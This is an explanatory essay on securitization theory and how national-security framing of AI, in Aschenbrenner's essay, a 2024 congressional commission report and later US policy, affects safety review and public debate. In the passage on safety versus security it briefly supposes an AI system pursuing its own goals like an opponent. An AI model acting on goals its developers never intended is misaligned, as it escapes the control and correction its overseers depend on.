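# Securitization of AI: How National Security Framing Affects Safety Review and Public Deliberation

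## What securitization theory says

The securitization of artificial intelligence (AI) is the process by which a political community comes to accept AI as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures, such as secrecy, emergency orders or bypassing usual procedures. The threat may lie in the technology itself or in what a rival state could do with it. The concept comes from international relations. Ole Wæver, a Danish political scientist, began developing it in the late 1980s, and he and Barry Buzan, with colleagues at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, turned it into a general theory. Academics call the group the Copenhagen School.

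A government that treats AI as a matter of survival might test the most capable models very thoroughly, or hardly at all. Either way, it may keep outsiders from seeing the results and remove the question of what to build from public debate. Treating AI as a security issue can therefore lead to more safety measures while making it harder for independent reviewers to examine them.

### Doing something by saying "security"

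Reformers in the 1980s wanted to widen the idea of security beyond armies and war to include the environment, welfare or migration. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver objected that they, like the traditionalists they were attacking, assumed that security is a real condition that exists before anyone speaks of it and that more of it is always better. He drew on the philosophy of language to explain what makes something a security problem. Saying "I bet" or "I promise" is itself the act of betting or promising. Wæver argues that when a representative of the state says "security" about some development, that person is likewise performing an act, claiming a special right to use any means necessary to stop it.

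Securitization theory draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who held that utterances that perform an act are neither true nor false. *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) explains that they succeed under certain conditions. A bigamist who says "I do" has not made a false statement, but the marriage does not take place. Applied to security, this idea shifts attention from whether a threat is real to what happens when someone declares it.

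Securitization theory accepts that threats can be real, as when an army is approaching, but danger alone does not explain which threats get emergency treatment. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the theory, gives the standard comparison: traffic kills many more people each year than terrorism does, yet societies accept road deaths as a given, while governments since September 2001 have cited terrorism to justify mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and war.

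### The parts of a securitization

Most of the theory's vocabulary comes from *Security* (1998), in which Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde present security as a particular type of politics that can occur in many areas of public life. The securitizing actor is whoever declares that something faces a threat to its existence, usually a person or body with some standing, such as a minister or a government. The referent object is the thing in danger. It is usually the state, but it can be an industry, a religious community or a local species, provided that people see its claim to survival as legitimate. When it is humanity as a whole, scholars speak of macrosecuritization.

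An existential threat is one that makes every other question pointless if nobody stops it. Wæver's test, for a state, is whether the challenge decides if the state is "to be or not to be". A country that has lost its sovereignty, for example, can no longer decide its own budget. Someone who calls a threat existential is therefore asking for it to take priority over all competing goods, which gives the claim its political force.

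The audience consists of those whose acceptance the actor needs, such as a legislature, officials or the public. Until they accept the claim, the actor has made only a securitizing move. Once they accept it, the move becomes securitization, and they tolerate the actor breaking rules they would otherwise expect it to obey. These breaches are called exceptional measures and range from secrecy to the use of force.

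Buzan and his co-authors place issues on a scale from non-politicized to politicized to securitized. The state leaves a non-politicized issue alone, and hardly anyone argues about it. A politicized issue is part of public policy. It takes up government time and money, and people contest it under the normal rules. An issue is securitized when the actor has gone past those rules, into what they call "a special kind of politics". Issues can move in both directions. Desecuritization returns an issue to ordinary politics, meaning public argument, legislation, regulation and judicial review, where security is weighed against other goods.

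Stritzel sets out three conditions that, according to the 1998 book, help a securitizing move succeed. The speaker has to follow the grammar of security, a story in which survival is at stake and urgent action takes priority over everything else. The speaker also needs authority in the eyes of the audience. Finally, the alleged threat should have features that fit the story; tanks massing at a border are easier to present as a mortal danger than a falling birth rate. The move can still fail even when these conditions are met. Wæver describes the securitizing actor as risking some of its general authority to fend off one particular challenge. If a government declares an emergency and nobody follows, it publicly reveals how little of that authority it has left.

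### Communist Eastern Europe as an example

Wæver developed the theory using the communist regimes of Central and Eastern Europe, a case that illustrates each of its parts. The securitizing actors were the party leaderships. The referent object was what they called order, which they systematically tied to the survival of the system and its elites. The threat came mostly from their own citizens. Western governments had little fear of their citizens, so they used the word "security" mostly for missiles and Soviet diplomacy. The eastern regimes had much weaker support at home and regarded almost any contact between their societies and the West as potentially destabilizing. East Germany could therefore treat a human rights petition as a security matter, even though the same petition would have been ordinary politics in West Germany.

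The audience that mattered was the party's inner circle, because the population had no real vote. In earlier crises, the old leader went, a new one called for the restoration of order, and the elite went along. On Wæver's account, the call worked because it came from someone in the right position, and it hardly mattered whether it was true. Exceptional measures followed, if necessary with the help of what he calls "friends with tanks", as in Czechoslovakia in 1968.

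From the late 1960s, West German governments tried to narrow the range of things that eastern elites could call security issues. Willy Brandt's policy was to stabilize the status quo in order to overcome it, because removing what looked like a threat to the regimes would also remove an excuse for repression. The human rights talks under the Helsinki Accords let both sides negotiate where normal exchange ended and interference began. Desecuritization came through negotiation until 1989, when it happened all at once. Nobody in the leaderships wanted to stand up and call for order in the final crisis, and Wæver describes the collapse as a speech act that failed.

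By 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev had signalled that the Soviet Union would not send tanks, which may itself explain why the regimes did not invoke security. Wæver grants that a regime needs the means of repression as well as the language of security, and he claims only that détente softened these societies, not that it brought about the events of 1989. He does not offer a way to tell how much effect the language had on its own. The same difficulty comes up whenever someone blames a security framing for a policy.

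### Why Wæver wants less security

Wæver's conclusion was "less security, more politics!" He defines both security and insecurity as situations in which people face a security problem, and the difference is whether they have a response to it. He would prefer that nobody think of the matter as a security problem at all, and that people handle it as trade, culture, law or ordinary disagreement.

One reason is that those who run the state decide what counts as a threat to it, so they can always try to take control of an issue by labeling it a security matter. Wæver doubts that a purer definition of security, one that belongs to the people, can fix this. Another reason is that the label brings the logic of war with it. Wæver draws on Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who argued that entering a war is a political decision, but that whoever has entered must fight by war's own rules or lose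 the political aim too. Each side has reason to use all its strength. Wæver thinks the same pattern of challenge, resistance and escalation occurs when people treat an economic or social problem as a matter of security.

Wæver tests this on the environment. Campaigners began calling it a security issue in the 1980s, and after 1989 a security establishment in search of a new purpose did the same. The label is attractive because few others mobilize attention and resources as well, but Wæver collects warnings against it from several colleagues. Richard Moss pointed out that it invites a centralized response by the state, which suits an invasion but not most ecological problems. Daniel Deudney worried about us-against-them thinking, which among other things draws attention away from one's own pollution. Buzan recognized the label's mobilizing power but still leaned towards making producers and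 tax officials count environmental costs rather than giving the state emergency powers.

Wæver's judgement concerns the usual consequences of treating an issue as a security matter, and he says only that doing so is "not always an improvement". Some critics reply that climate change is grave enough to need the mobilization he distrusts, and later writers have proposed moral criteria for identifying such cases.

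### Safety and security

Buzan also objected to "environmental security" because environmental damage is mostly unintentional, whereas security, in the tradition Wæver describes, concerns a contest of wills in which one actor tries to override another's sovereignty. Danish uses one word, *sikkerhed*, for both safety and security. In English, safety concerns harm from any source, such as a bridge collapse, a drug's side effect, or an AI system doing something its developers never intended. Security concerns harm by an adversary, such as a saboteur or a foreign intelligence service that steals an AI model.

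The work differs too. An engineer who finds out why a bridge fell publishes the reason, so that nobody builds another like it. An officer who guards a bridge keeps its weak points quiet. If officials reclassify a safety problem as a security problem, they may therefore cut off the publicity on which the repair depends. (Computer security is a partial exception, since researchers there routinely publish flaws once a fix exists.)

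Securitization is distinct from both safety, which concerns accidents, and security, which concerns opponents. Banks use locks and auditors against thieves every day without suspending ordinary rules. In 2020, governments shut down whole countries over a virus, which has no will. An AI system that pursued its own goals would be hard to classify as a safety or a security problem, because it would be a kind of accident that behaves in some respects like an opponent.

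### What the critics changed

The weakest part of the Copenhagen theory is its account of the relationship between speaker and audience. Stritzel points to a single page of the 1998 book that describes securitization both as a process of constructing a shared understanding and as an act performed by the utterance itself. These descriptions cannot both be complete, because if the audience must agree, the utterance is only an attempt to securitize. The theory's founders also leave unclear which audience counts when there are several, how to tell whether it agrees, and what agreement means under a dictator. Wæver has conceded that "audience" needs a better definition.

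Thierry Balzacq revised the theory to address this gap. In his version, a securitizing actor uses metaphors, images, stereotypes, emotions and policy tools, in a particular setting, to persuade an audience that something is so threatening that it requires an immediate, tailor-made policy. The effect of the words depends partly on the memories and fears the audience already has. In *‘Securitization’ revisited* (2016), Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka call the older view internalist because it holds that an utterance changes its own context. The revised view is externalist because it holds that context also determines who gets a hearing and which claims sound absurd. Vuori still defends the speech-act reading and argues that it can take context seriously without becoming a study of social causes.

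Scholars also distinguish between kinds of audience. Mark Salter identifies popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations, so a claim that persuades a crowd may not persuade engineers. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka take a more useful distinction from Paul Roe's work on the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. An audience can give moral support or a formal mandate, such as a vote in the legislature. Tony Blair, then prime minister, did not win over public opinion, but he secured Parliament's agreement, and the invasion went ahead. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* similarly distinguishes a legal audience, which the rules of the state designate, from a political one, which depends on who the actors think matters.

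Researchers still have no settled way to measure whether an audience has accepted the claim. One proposal is to treat a change of policy as the sign of acceptance. But a researcher who does this cannot then argue that acceptance caused the change, because the reasoning would be circular.

Didier Bigo, Jef Huysmans and others, often called the Paris School, objected to the original theory's focus on dramatic speeches and moments of acceptance. Much of what states do in the name of security involves neither. It is the daily work of police officers, border guards and intelligence officers, who rely on routines and databases and have influence because they are believed to know the dangers better than outsiders do. Bigo argues that these professionals have grouped migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking into one "security continuum", so officials treat them all as security problems and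 overlook, for example, the inequality behind migration. Balzacq observed something similar in the European Union's information systems, where some staff who had done other work became security professionals as databases became able to exchange records.

Tugba Basaran's study of law is the hardest for the Copenhagen School to accommodate. She found that governments often use ordinary legislation to create seemingly exceptional arrangements, such as the airport waiting zones where they hold travellers. Anyone who looks only for broken rules will miss such cases. But accepting her correction means counting routine administration under ordinary law as securitization, and it is then hard to name a government activity concerned with danger that does not count.

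Olaf Corry's objection came from climate policy. Governments spoke about climate change in the language of danger, yet they neither suspended the rules nor treated it like any other item of business, and the Copenhagen scale had no place for this. In 2012 Corry proposed one, which he called "riskification". Someone who speaks of a threat points to a direct cause of harm, typically an enemy. Someone who speaks of a risk points to conditions that make harm possible, and a society can manage those for decades without defeating anybody. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, bring the distinction to American texts on AI, with a comparison that they adapted from Mark Rhinard and colleagues:

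| | Threat-based securitization | Risk-based securitization | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What speakers describe | Direct harm that endangers the existence of something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | Something that people can measure, adjust and govern |
| What they call for | Defence against an outside threat | Better governance and more resilience | The greatest benefit, after trade-offs with other goods |
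| What acceptance justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy and unconstrained action | Precaution, including safety margins | Compromise between competing goods |

To tell security talk from risk talk, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for explicit threat language and an urgent tone as signs of the first, and for underlying causes, everyday dangers and conventional regulation as signs of the second. Vocabulary alone is not enough to separate them. Across their 25 texts, the label "risk" coincided with "security" 145 times and with "regulation" only 66 times, so a speaker who says "risk" may not be thinking of safety margins. Risk talk also has its own drawback. Unlike an enemy, who can surrender, a condition that might cause harm never quite goes away, so precaution against it has no natural end.

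In the original theory, a speaker makes a claim and an audience judges it. Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009), point out that hardly anyone in the audience can judge a claim about computer networks, a problem that arises in any technical field. Speakers can exploit this through what Hansen and Nissenbaum call "technification," which means presenting an issue as one that only experts can assess, and the experts' answer as politically neutral. This gives experts the authority a securitizing actor needs. It also makes it easy to dismiss lay critics as having failed to understand the issue.

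Technification, which presents an issue as one for technical experts, is hard to argue with because its premise is often partly true. Most citizens cannot audit the software of a power grid, for example. But they can still judge questions that are not technical, including which risks are worth running, who should bear them, and how far to trust the auditors.

### Four questions to ask of any case

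Anyone who says that a government has securitized AI, or anything else, should be able to answer these:

1. Did someone make a securitizing move? There has to be a speaker, a referent object and a claim that its survival is at stake. Talk of risk, cost or competitiveness does not qualify by itself.
2. Who accepted it? The answer should name an audience, distinguish moral support from a formal mandate, and rest on some evidence of acceptance other than the policy itself.
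3. What rule did the measure break? If it broke none, the case may be one of routine practice, like Basaran's airport zones, or it may be ordinary politics in loud language.
4. Would the government have taken the measure anyway? Officials have other reasons to want secrecy and control, from bureaucratic habit to the wish to avoid embarrassment, and a security claim may only supply the wording for a decision they had already made. The best evidence lies in plans that predate the claim, and in how the same officials treat similar matters where nobody has mentioned survival.

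## How AI came to be presented as a matter of national survival

American officials linked AI to national security years before anyone proposed a Manhattan Project for it. In 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise it and the president, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found 696 references to China in the commission report they analyzed. Such documents mostly treated AI as a way to make soldiers and spies better at their existing jobs. Two texts in 2024 went much further. In June Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that the survival of the free world depended on who first built AI far beyond human ability. In November an official commission asked Congress to fund a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across cognitive tasks.

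### The two texts of 2024

In *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay, Aschenbrenner (2024) forecast that AGI could arrive by about 2027. Automated researchers would then speed up AI research in an "intelligence explosion" that would end in superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human. He expected the government to recognize this and start some form of AGI project, which he called The Project, by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner also founded an AI investment firm, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells caution that his professional interests may have influenced his views.

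The November text is the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress created the commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security, so its members approach any product as a security question. All twelve members approved the report. They recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". They defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

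The commissioners said Congress should give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It should also direct the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX Rating", the higher of two grades in the system that moves defense orders to the front of a supplier's queue.

| | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, November 2024 |
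|---|---|---|
| Actor | A former insider with no public office | An advisory body that reports to Congress |
| Threat | China builds or steals superintelligence first | China overtakes the United States in key technologies |
| Referent object | The free world, with the United States as its defender | American economic and military leadership |
| Urgency | AGI perhaps by 2027, and every month of lead counts | A race, with no date |
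| Measure demanded | Secrecy at the AI laboratories and a government project | A crash programme with long contracts and priority for supplies |

Aschenbrenner's essay contains every part of a securitizing move. He argues that an enemy could gain complete military dominance, that the free world might not survive it, that time is short, and that the government has to step in. He held no public office, but he had authority because he had worked inside a leading AI laboratory at a time when few outsiders could check what insiders expected. Hansen and Nissenbaum had described this kind of technical authority in debates on computer security.

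The commission had official standing and an audience in Congress, but it claimed less. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind the recommendation, warns that Chinese progress "threatens U.S. economic and military leadership", may weaken deterrence in the Pacific and could tip the global balance of power. A country can survive losing its economic and military lead. The suggestion that survival is at stake comes mainly from the comparison with the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, because accepting that comparison means accepting that there is an emergency.

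The steps the commission asked for are milder than the name suggests. Congress can authorize long contracts and priority ratings by ordinary statute, and neither requires secrecy. The commission called for an exceptional effort but identified no rule that the government would have to break. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly so that the United States could slow down without falling behind when the technology became dangerous. The commissioners, by contrast, attached no safety review to their programme and did not explain how anyone would control an AGI after acquiring it.

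### Aschenbrenner's case for a lead

Aschenbrenner makes the military argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, the essay's chapter on China, by comparison with the 1991 Gulf War. An American-led coalition, whose technology he estimates was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 dead to Iraq's 20,000 to 50,000. He reasons that superintelligence could compress a century of military invention into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years would matter as much as the coalition's did. He thinks the advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find the quietest submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable an opponent's missiles before launch.

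Getting from faster research to a finished arsenal is a large step. The 1991 Gulf War coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them. Aschenbrenner acknowledges "many frictions that could slow things down", but argues that nothing godlike is necessary because a billion superintelligent scientists would get far enough. His argument also depends on robots that can build factories and weapons quickly, which is a separate forecast from superintelligence.

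In mid-2024 he rated China's models as comparable at best to those of second-tier American laboratories. He treated a Chinese race for AGI as a future possibility, writing about what would follow "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI" (the Chinese Communist Party). He thought China could then catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing whatever else it needed. Chinese manufacturers had shown that they could make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, a widely used AI chip, and in ten years China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

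The essay is most concrete about theft. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter, Aschenbrenner complains that the laboratories measure their security against "random tech startups" when they should measure it against national defence projects. By his account, they could barely keep out amateur hackers, let alone China's Ministry of State Security. A spy could steal their algorithmic secrets, which let a company train a better model with the same computing power, or a model's weights, the numbers that it acquires in training and that amount to the finished product. A thief with the weights of an automated AI researcher could skip the training and start its own intelligence explosion, perhaps with less caution than the owner.

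One can accept this argument without accepting the rest. Aschenbrenner names North Korea and Iran, as well as China, as possible thieves, and a reader who worries only about terrorists or accidents has the same reason to want the weights secured. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells similarly argue that if the US government required companies to protect their weights from China, dangerous models would also be harder for groups that no government controls to obtain.

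Aschenbrenner also wants a lead because safety takes time. He calls controlling AI systems much smarter than people an unsolved but solvable problem, and expects the attempt to be tense. Developers might have to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to get better assurances, or shift much of their computing power from making AI more capable to making sure it does what they intend. A country two years ahead could do that, but one only two months ahead would have "no margin at all for safety" and would press on out of fear.

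He calls the hope for a treaty "fanciful". He argues that any government convinced enough of AI's power to take the dangers seriously would also see what it could gain by winning, and would suspect its rivals of seeing this too. Breaking out of an agreement would be easy and would bring an enormous advantage. He therefore wants an alliance of democracies to get well ahead and then impose safety norms on everyone else. His model is nuclear nonproliferation, in which the United States offered help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology in exchange for restraint and backed the arrangement with its own military power.

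On Aschenbrenner's premises, a leading government has reason not to use its lead to slow down. If a few months' delay can mean "being permanently left behind", a government that gives up six months risks what it entered the race to protect, and it will seldom know exactly how far behind its rival is. Wæver expected security language to bring this logic of war with it.

Aschenbrenner can reply that some lead is still better for safety than none. That is true if the race is coming anyway, but much less so if the call to race helps to start it. This is a serious possibility on his own account, in which the rival has not yet recognized what is at stake, because an American crash programme is the kind of thing that would alert it. Racing is also more dangerous if both governments believe his claim about nuclear deterrence. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that a state which expects its rival to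 gain an insurmountable advantage might attack the rival's data centers first.

### The evidence for a Chinese race

Aschenbrenner had treated a Chinese race to AGI as a likely future. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners and an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, presented it as a fact, telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Critics of the report soon pointed out that nothing in its nearly 800 pages supported his claim. The report's few mentions of AGI all come where the commissioners recommend that the United States acquire it.

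The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission did collect a good deal of evidence for a related claim, that China wants to lead the world in the AI industry and to use AI in war. In May 2017, a Google program beat China's top player of the board game Go, which Chinese commentators described as a "Sputnik moment". Two months later, the State Council published a plan to make China a leader in AI by 2030. By one estimate, China's state-led investment in semiconductors has exceeded $150 billion since 2014. In 2023, Chinese government departments set out to raise national computing power by about half in two years, and by mid-2024 around 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models.

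The military evidence is more limited. The commissioners cite an analysis of almost 2,000 contracts that the Chinese armed forces awarded between April and November 2020. Of these, 119 appeared to relate directly to AI, most often to vehicles that drive, sail or fly themselves, and only 4 percent of the 119 concerned command and control. The commissioners warn that the data are dated, coming from before the release of ChatGPT, and cover only unclassified purchases.

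The commissioners concluded that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. Chinese companies trailed by about five years in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. More than a dozen engineers and industry insiders had told the *New York Times* that Chinese generative AI was at least a year behind, and Joe Tsai, the chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, put the gap at two years or more. The commissioners also suspected that censorship would hold Chinese models back, since developers had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions to show that their systems gave politically "safe" answers. However, by June 2024 some analysts judged that two Chinese models had matched OpenAI's GPT-4 on certain measures.

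Critics compared this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in nuclear missiles that turned out not to exist. The comparison fits Helberg's statement better than the report, because the commission never claimed that China was ahead in AI models.

The critics also listed mistakes that a specialist would have caught. The commissioners refer to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and call OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company. They also make the nonsensical claim that generative models "transmit algorithms into text". Their definition of AGI treats being as good as people and surpassing the best of them at everything as the same thing. (The trade outlet MeriTalk quoted the definition with "usurp" in place of "surpass", which changes a claim about ability into one about power.) These mistakes are weak evidence against the recommendation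 itself, since someone can get product names wrong and still be right about the stakes. But they suggest that no AI specialist read the draft closely, even though the recommendation was the commission's leading request to Congress.

The missing evidence of a Chinese AGI programme is more serious, because the recommendation is to race. Its defenders can reply that the United States might want to be first whatever China is doing, and would be foolish to wait for proof. That may be a good argument for investment, but it gives no reason for a wartime pace. They can also reply that governments do not announce such programmes. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission received classified briefings and may put what it learns in a classified annex, so stronger evidence could exist. Members of Congress might be able to read it there, but the public would have to take the claim on trust.

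### Counting the words

Several researchers have tried to measure security language in texts on AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analyzed 25 texts from scientific and technical organizations or experts, American government bodies, and the press (CNN and the *New York Times*). They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "militarization". They based their initial list of codes on securitization theory and added to it after a first reading. They then compared each code's share of the markings in each document.

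Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found the clearest contrast between President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. "Regulation" made up 20.32% of the codings in the order and 3.34% in the report, while "militarization" made up 1.60% in the order and 10.67% in the report. They conclude that the White House under Biden treated AI mainly as a risk to manage, and that the commission treated it as a contest with an enemy.

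The study offers two explanations for why some documents present AI in terms of threats and others in terms of risks. Institutions may frame AI according to their mandates, with a defence body focusing on opponents and a civilian department on hazards. Or the difference may come from the party in power, since most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. The study cannot separate the two explanations, because it compares a commission that reported under Trump with an order that Biden signed. Trump's own orders count against a purely partisan explanation, since his 2020 order on federal agencies' use of AI contains much milder language than his 2019 order on American leadership in the field.

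The percentages look more exact than they are. Deciding what counts as "militarization" takes judgement, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells do not report having a second person code the texts to check for agreement. They looked for government documents that already discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so the sample cannot show how common security talk is in American policy overall. They also compared different kinds of texts, and an executive order will naturally be full of regulation because it tells agencies what to do. They cite nothing from Trump's second term, when the framing mattered most for policy.

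Counting codes can mislead because it does not distinguish an analyst who describes an arms race from a politician who calls for one. Among the government texts with a reported figure, the highest share of "militarization", 43.7%, belongs to a 2020 background paper from the Congressional Research Service, a nonpartisan office that explains issues to members of Congress and does not recommend policy. The share is high because the paper's subject was military AI.

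A critic of Aschenbrenner, who feared that he would steer governments away from protecting humanity as a whole, counted the terms used in *Situational Awareness*. The essay contains "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. "Existential" occurs seven times, but three of these concern an "existential race" with China, and only one clearly refers to the danger that AGI poses to humanity. The count supports a reader's impression that the enemy in the essay is usually a government. But it misses passages in which Aschenbrenner expresses concern for humanity in other words. In the chapter on China alone, he writes of "mankind", "self-destruction" and "extraordinary new means of mass death".

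Aschenbrenner's usual referent object, "the free world", is also hard to classify. As in the Cold War, it is larger than a state but smaller than humanity, so his claim is strictly speaking a kind of macrosecuritization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells still class it as national securitization because the United States stands in for the free world and the threat is a rival state, and this seems right in practice.

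In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) used a more elaborate method on official texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. For each, they built a network linking terms that appeared in the same 15-word stretch. To find the terms most closely tied to "safety", they calculated a score comparing how often two terms occurred together with how often they would by chance, where 0 means no more often than chance and 1 means always. They also counted each term's connections and identified the terms with the best-connected neighbours.

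| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected term | high risk (0.367) | risk (0.388) | *anquan*, which means both safety and security (0.286) |
| Term with the best-connected neighbours | conformity assessment (0.455) | education (0.437) | generated content (0.484) |
| Term most closely tied to safety | health (0.517) | robustness (0.383) | stability (0.242) |

Guo and Zhang infer that the three governments mean different things by the same words. European officials treat AI as a product that needs a certificate. American officials treat it as a system whose faults engineers and sector regulators should reduce, and Chinese officials treat it as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. On this reading, an international agreement on "AI safety" could hide differences in what its signatories mean by the term.

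The American result seems at odds with the commission's talk of a race. None of the five most connected American terms refers to China, an enemy or war, and the terms with the best-connected neighbours include schools, jobs and finance. The choice of documents probably explains much of this. Guo and Zhang's example of an American text is Biden's 2023 order, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found to be full of regulation. Reports from defence bodies might have produced quite a different map.

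Some of their scores are also based on very little text. In the American documents, "robustness" appears in only 15 of the overlapping 15-word stretches, and 14 of those also contain "safety". A single use of a word would appear in about 15 stretches, because each stretch starts one word after the last. The finding that American officials understand safety as robustness therefore seems to depend on one sentence. The European link between safety and health has much stronger support, with 715 shared stretches. Guo and Zhang warn that policy texts record what governments say they will do, and that officials may act differently.

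Their study also assumes that all three governments have securitized AI, which leaves open why a government would want to. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), Jinghan Zeng had argued that China's central government speaks of AI as a security matter mainly to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about falling behind foreign technology and the Party's concern for its hold on power make the message persuasive. Zeng thought the strategy might work at home but damage China's aims abroad, because the same language makes other countries suspicious.

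Each side's suspicion has since reinforced the other's. In 2023 the State Council said foreign "containment" made it necessary to speed up China's technological self-reliance. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission cites this in its account of Chinese ambition, and reports elsewhere in the same chapter that American export controls had spurred the Chinese chip industry to develop faster. Each government can use the other's documents to justify its own position, a pattern that cannot be detected by counting words in one country at a time.

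Word counts also cannot show whether anyone accepted a claim or what legal effect a document has. Biden's order scores high on regulation, yet he based its reporting duties for AI developers on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute for mobilizing industry. The counts are most useful for showing that American institutions described AI in different ways before 2025. They are much weaker evidence that word choice changed policy.

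### The argument in office

After Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, officials with the power to act on the claim adopted parts of it. The following month, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He also warned against technology partnerships with authoritarian states, but most of the speech concerned growth, jobs and what he saw as excessive European regulation. These are ordinary political arguments, and they would count against safety rules even if China had no AI industry.

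The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 more bluntly described the competition as an "AI arms race". Defence officials' job includes planning for opponents, so the phrase alone reveals less than it would from a civilian department. But it presupposes a rival in the same race, which the commission's critics had said was missing in 2024.

In September 2026 Trump was still citing China as the reason not to slow AI down. Aschenbrenner had also cited China, but he wanted the United States to get ahead so that it could slow down at the dangerous moment. Trump's argument against slowing down applies at any time, including that moment.

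AI companies also make this argument. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes two scenarios for 2028 and writes that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." It warns that authoritarian governments could otherwise shape the rules for AI and automate repression, and it urges the United States not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The company may well believe this, but it also competes with Chinese developers and would gain from policies that hold them back. The same caution applies to Aschenbrenner, who is an investor.

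The government has not always acted as if AI were a matter of national survival. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach) compares the essay's forecasts with later events and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner had expected the national security establishment to tighten its control as the stakes became clear, but commercial deals and looser export controls moved policy in the opposite direction. A government convinced that its survival depended on staying ahead of China would have little reason to relax its controls on AI technology. Supporters of chip sales reply that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. That may be a sound commercial strategy, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few months' lead could decide whether the free world survives.

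## Whose acceptance turns the claim into policy

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress create and fund a Manhattan Project for AGI. Two years later Congress had done neither, although the claim had a very receptive audience. In February 2025 two commissioners were still making the case in an interview with Axios (2025), which described a "broad bipartisan appetite to outcompete China" and little interest in regulating AI.

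Congress instead set up a committee through Section 1535 of the annual defence act, which became law on December 18, 2025. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the committee must meet quarterly and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes the committee's job as forecasting AI development, assessing what adversaries are doing, and planning for systems such as AGI. The same act requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, Aschenbrenner's most concrete worry. These are ordinary legislative measures, and Congress would probably not have set a 2027 deadline for a report if it believed the country's survival depended on reaching AGI first.

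### The Genesis Mission

The executive branch was more receptive to the Manhattan Project comparison. In the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order of November 24, President Trump called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Apart from that comparison, the effort has little in common with the commission's programme.

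| | The commission's recommendation, 2024 | The Genesis Mission order, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Acquire AGI before anyone else | Use AI to speed up scientific discovery |
| Who has to act | Congress, by passing laws and voting money | The Energy Department, under existing law |
| Money | A dedicated fund and multiyear contracts | Whatever Congress appropriates |
| Claim on suppliers | The highest defence priority rating | None |
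| Role of companies | Contractors in a race to AGI | Research partners that share data, models and computing power |

The order mentions neither AGI nor China. Trump wrote of a race for "global technology dominance" but named no threat to anyone's survival, so the order is not a securitizing move. He told the Energy Department to build a computing platform where scientists can train AI models on federal data and use AI agents to test hypotheses in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. Users must pass vetting and follow classification rules, but Trump also asked for student fellowships and an annual report on the mission's results, including publications.

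Congress has been reluctant to fund Genesis. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft of November 2026 would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion in total, and companies have pledged $2.5 billion, partly in computing power and access to models. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that "we are limited by funding" and called Genesis "a decade-long endeavor", terms that would not have fit the wartime project.

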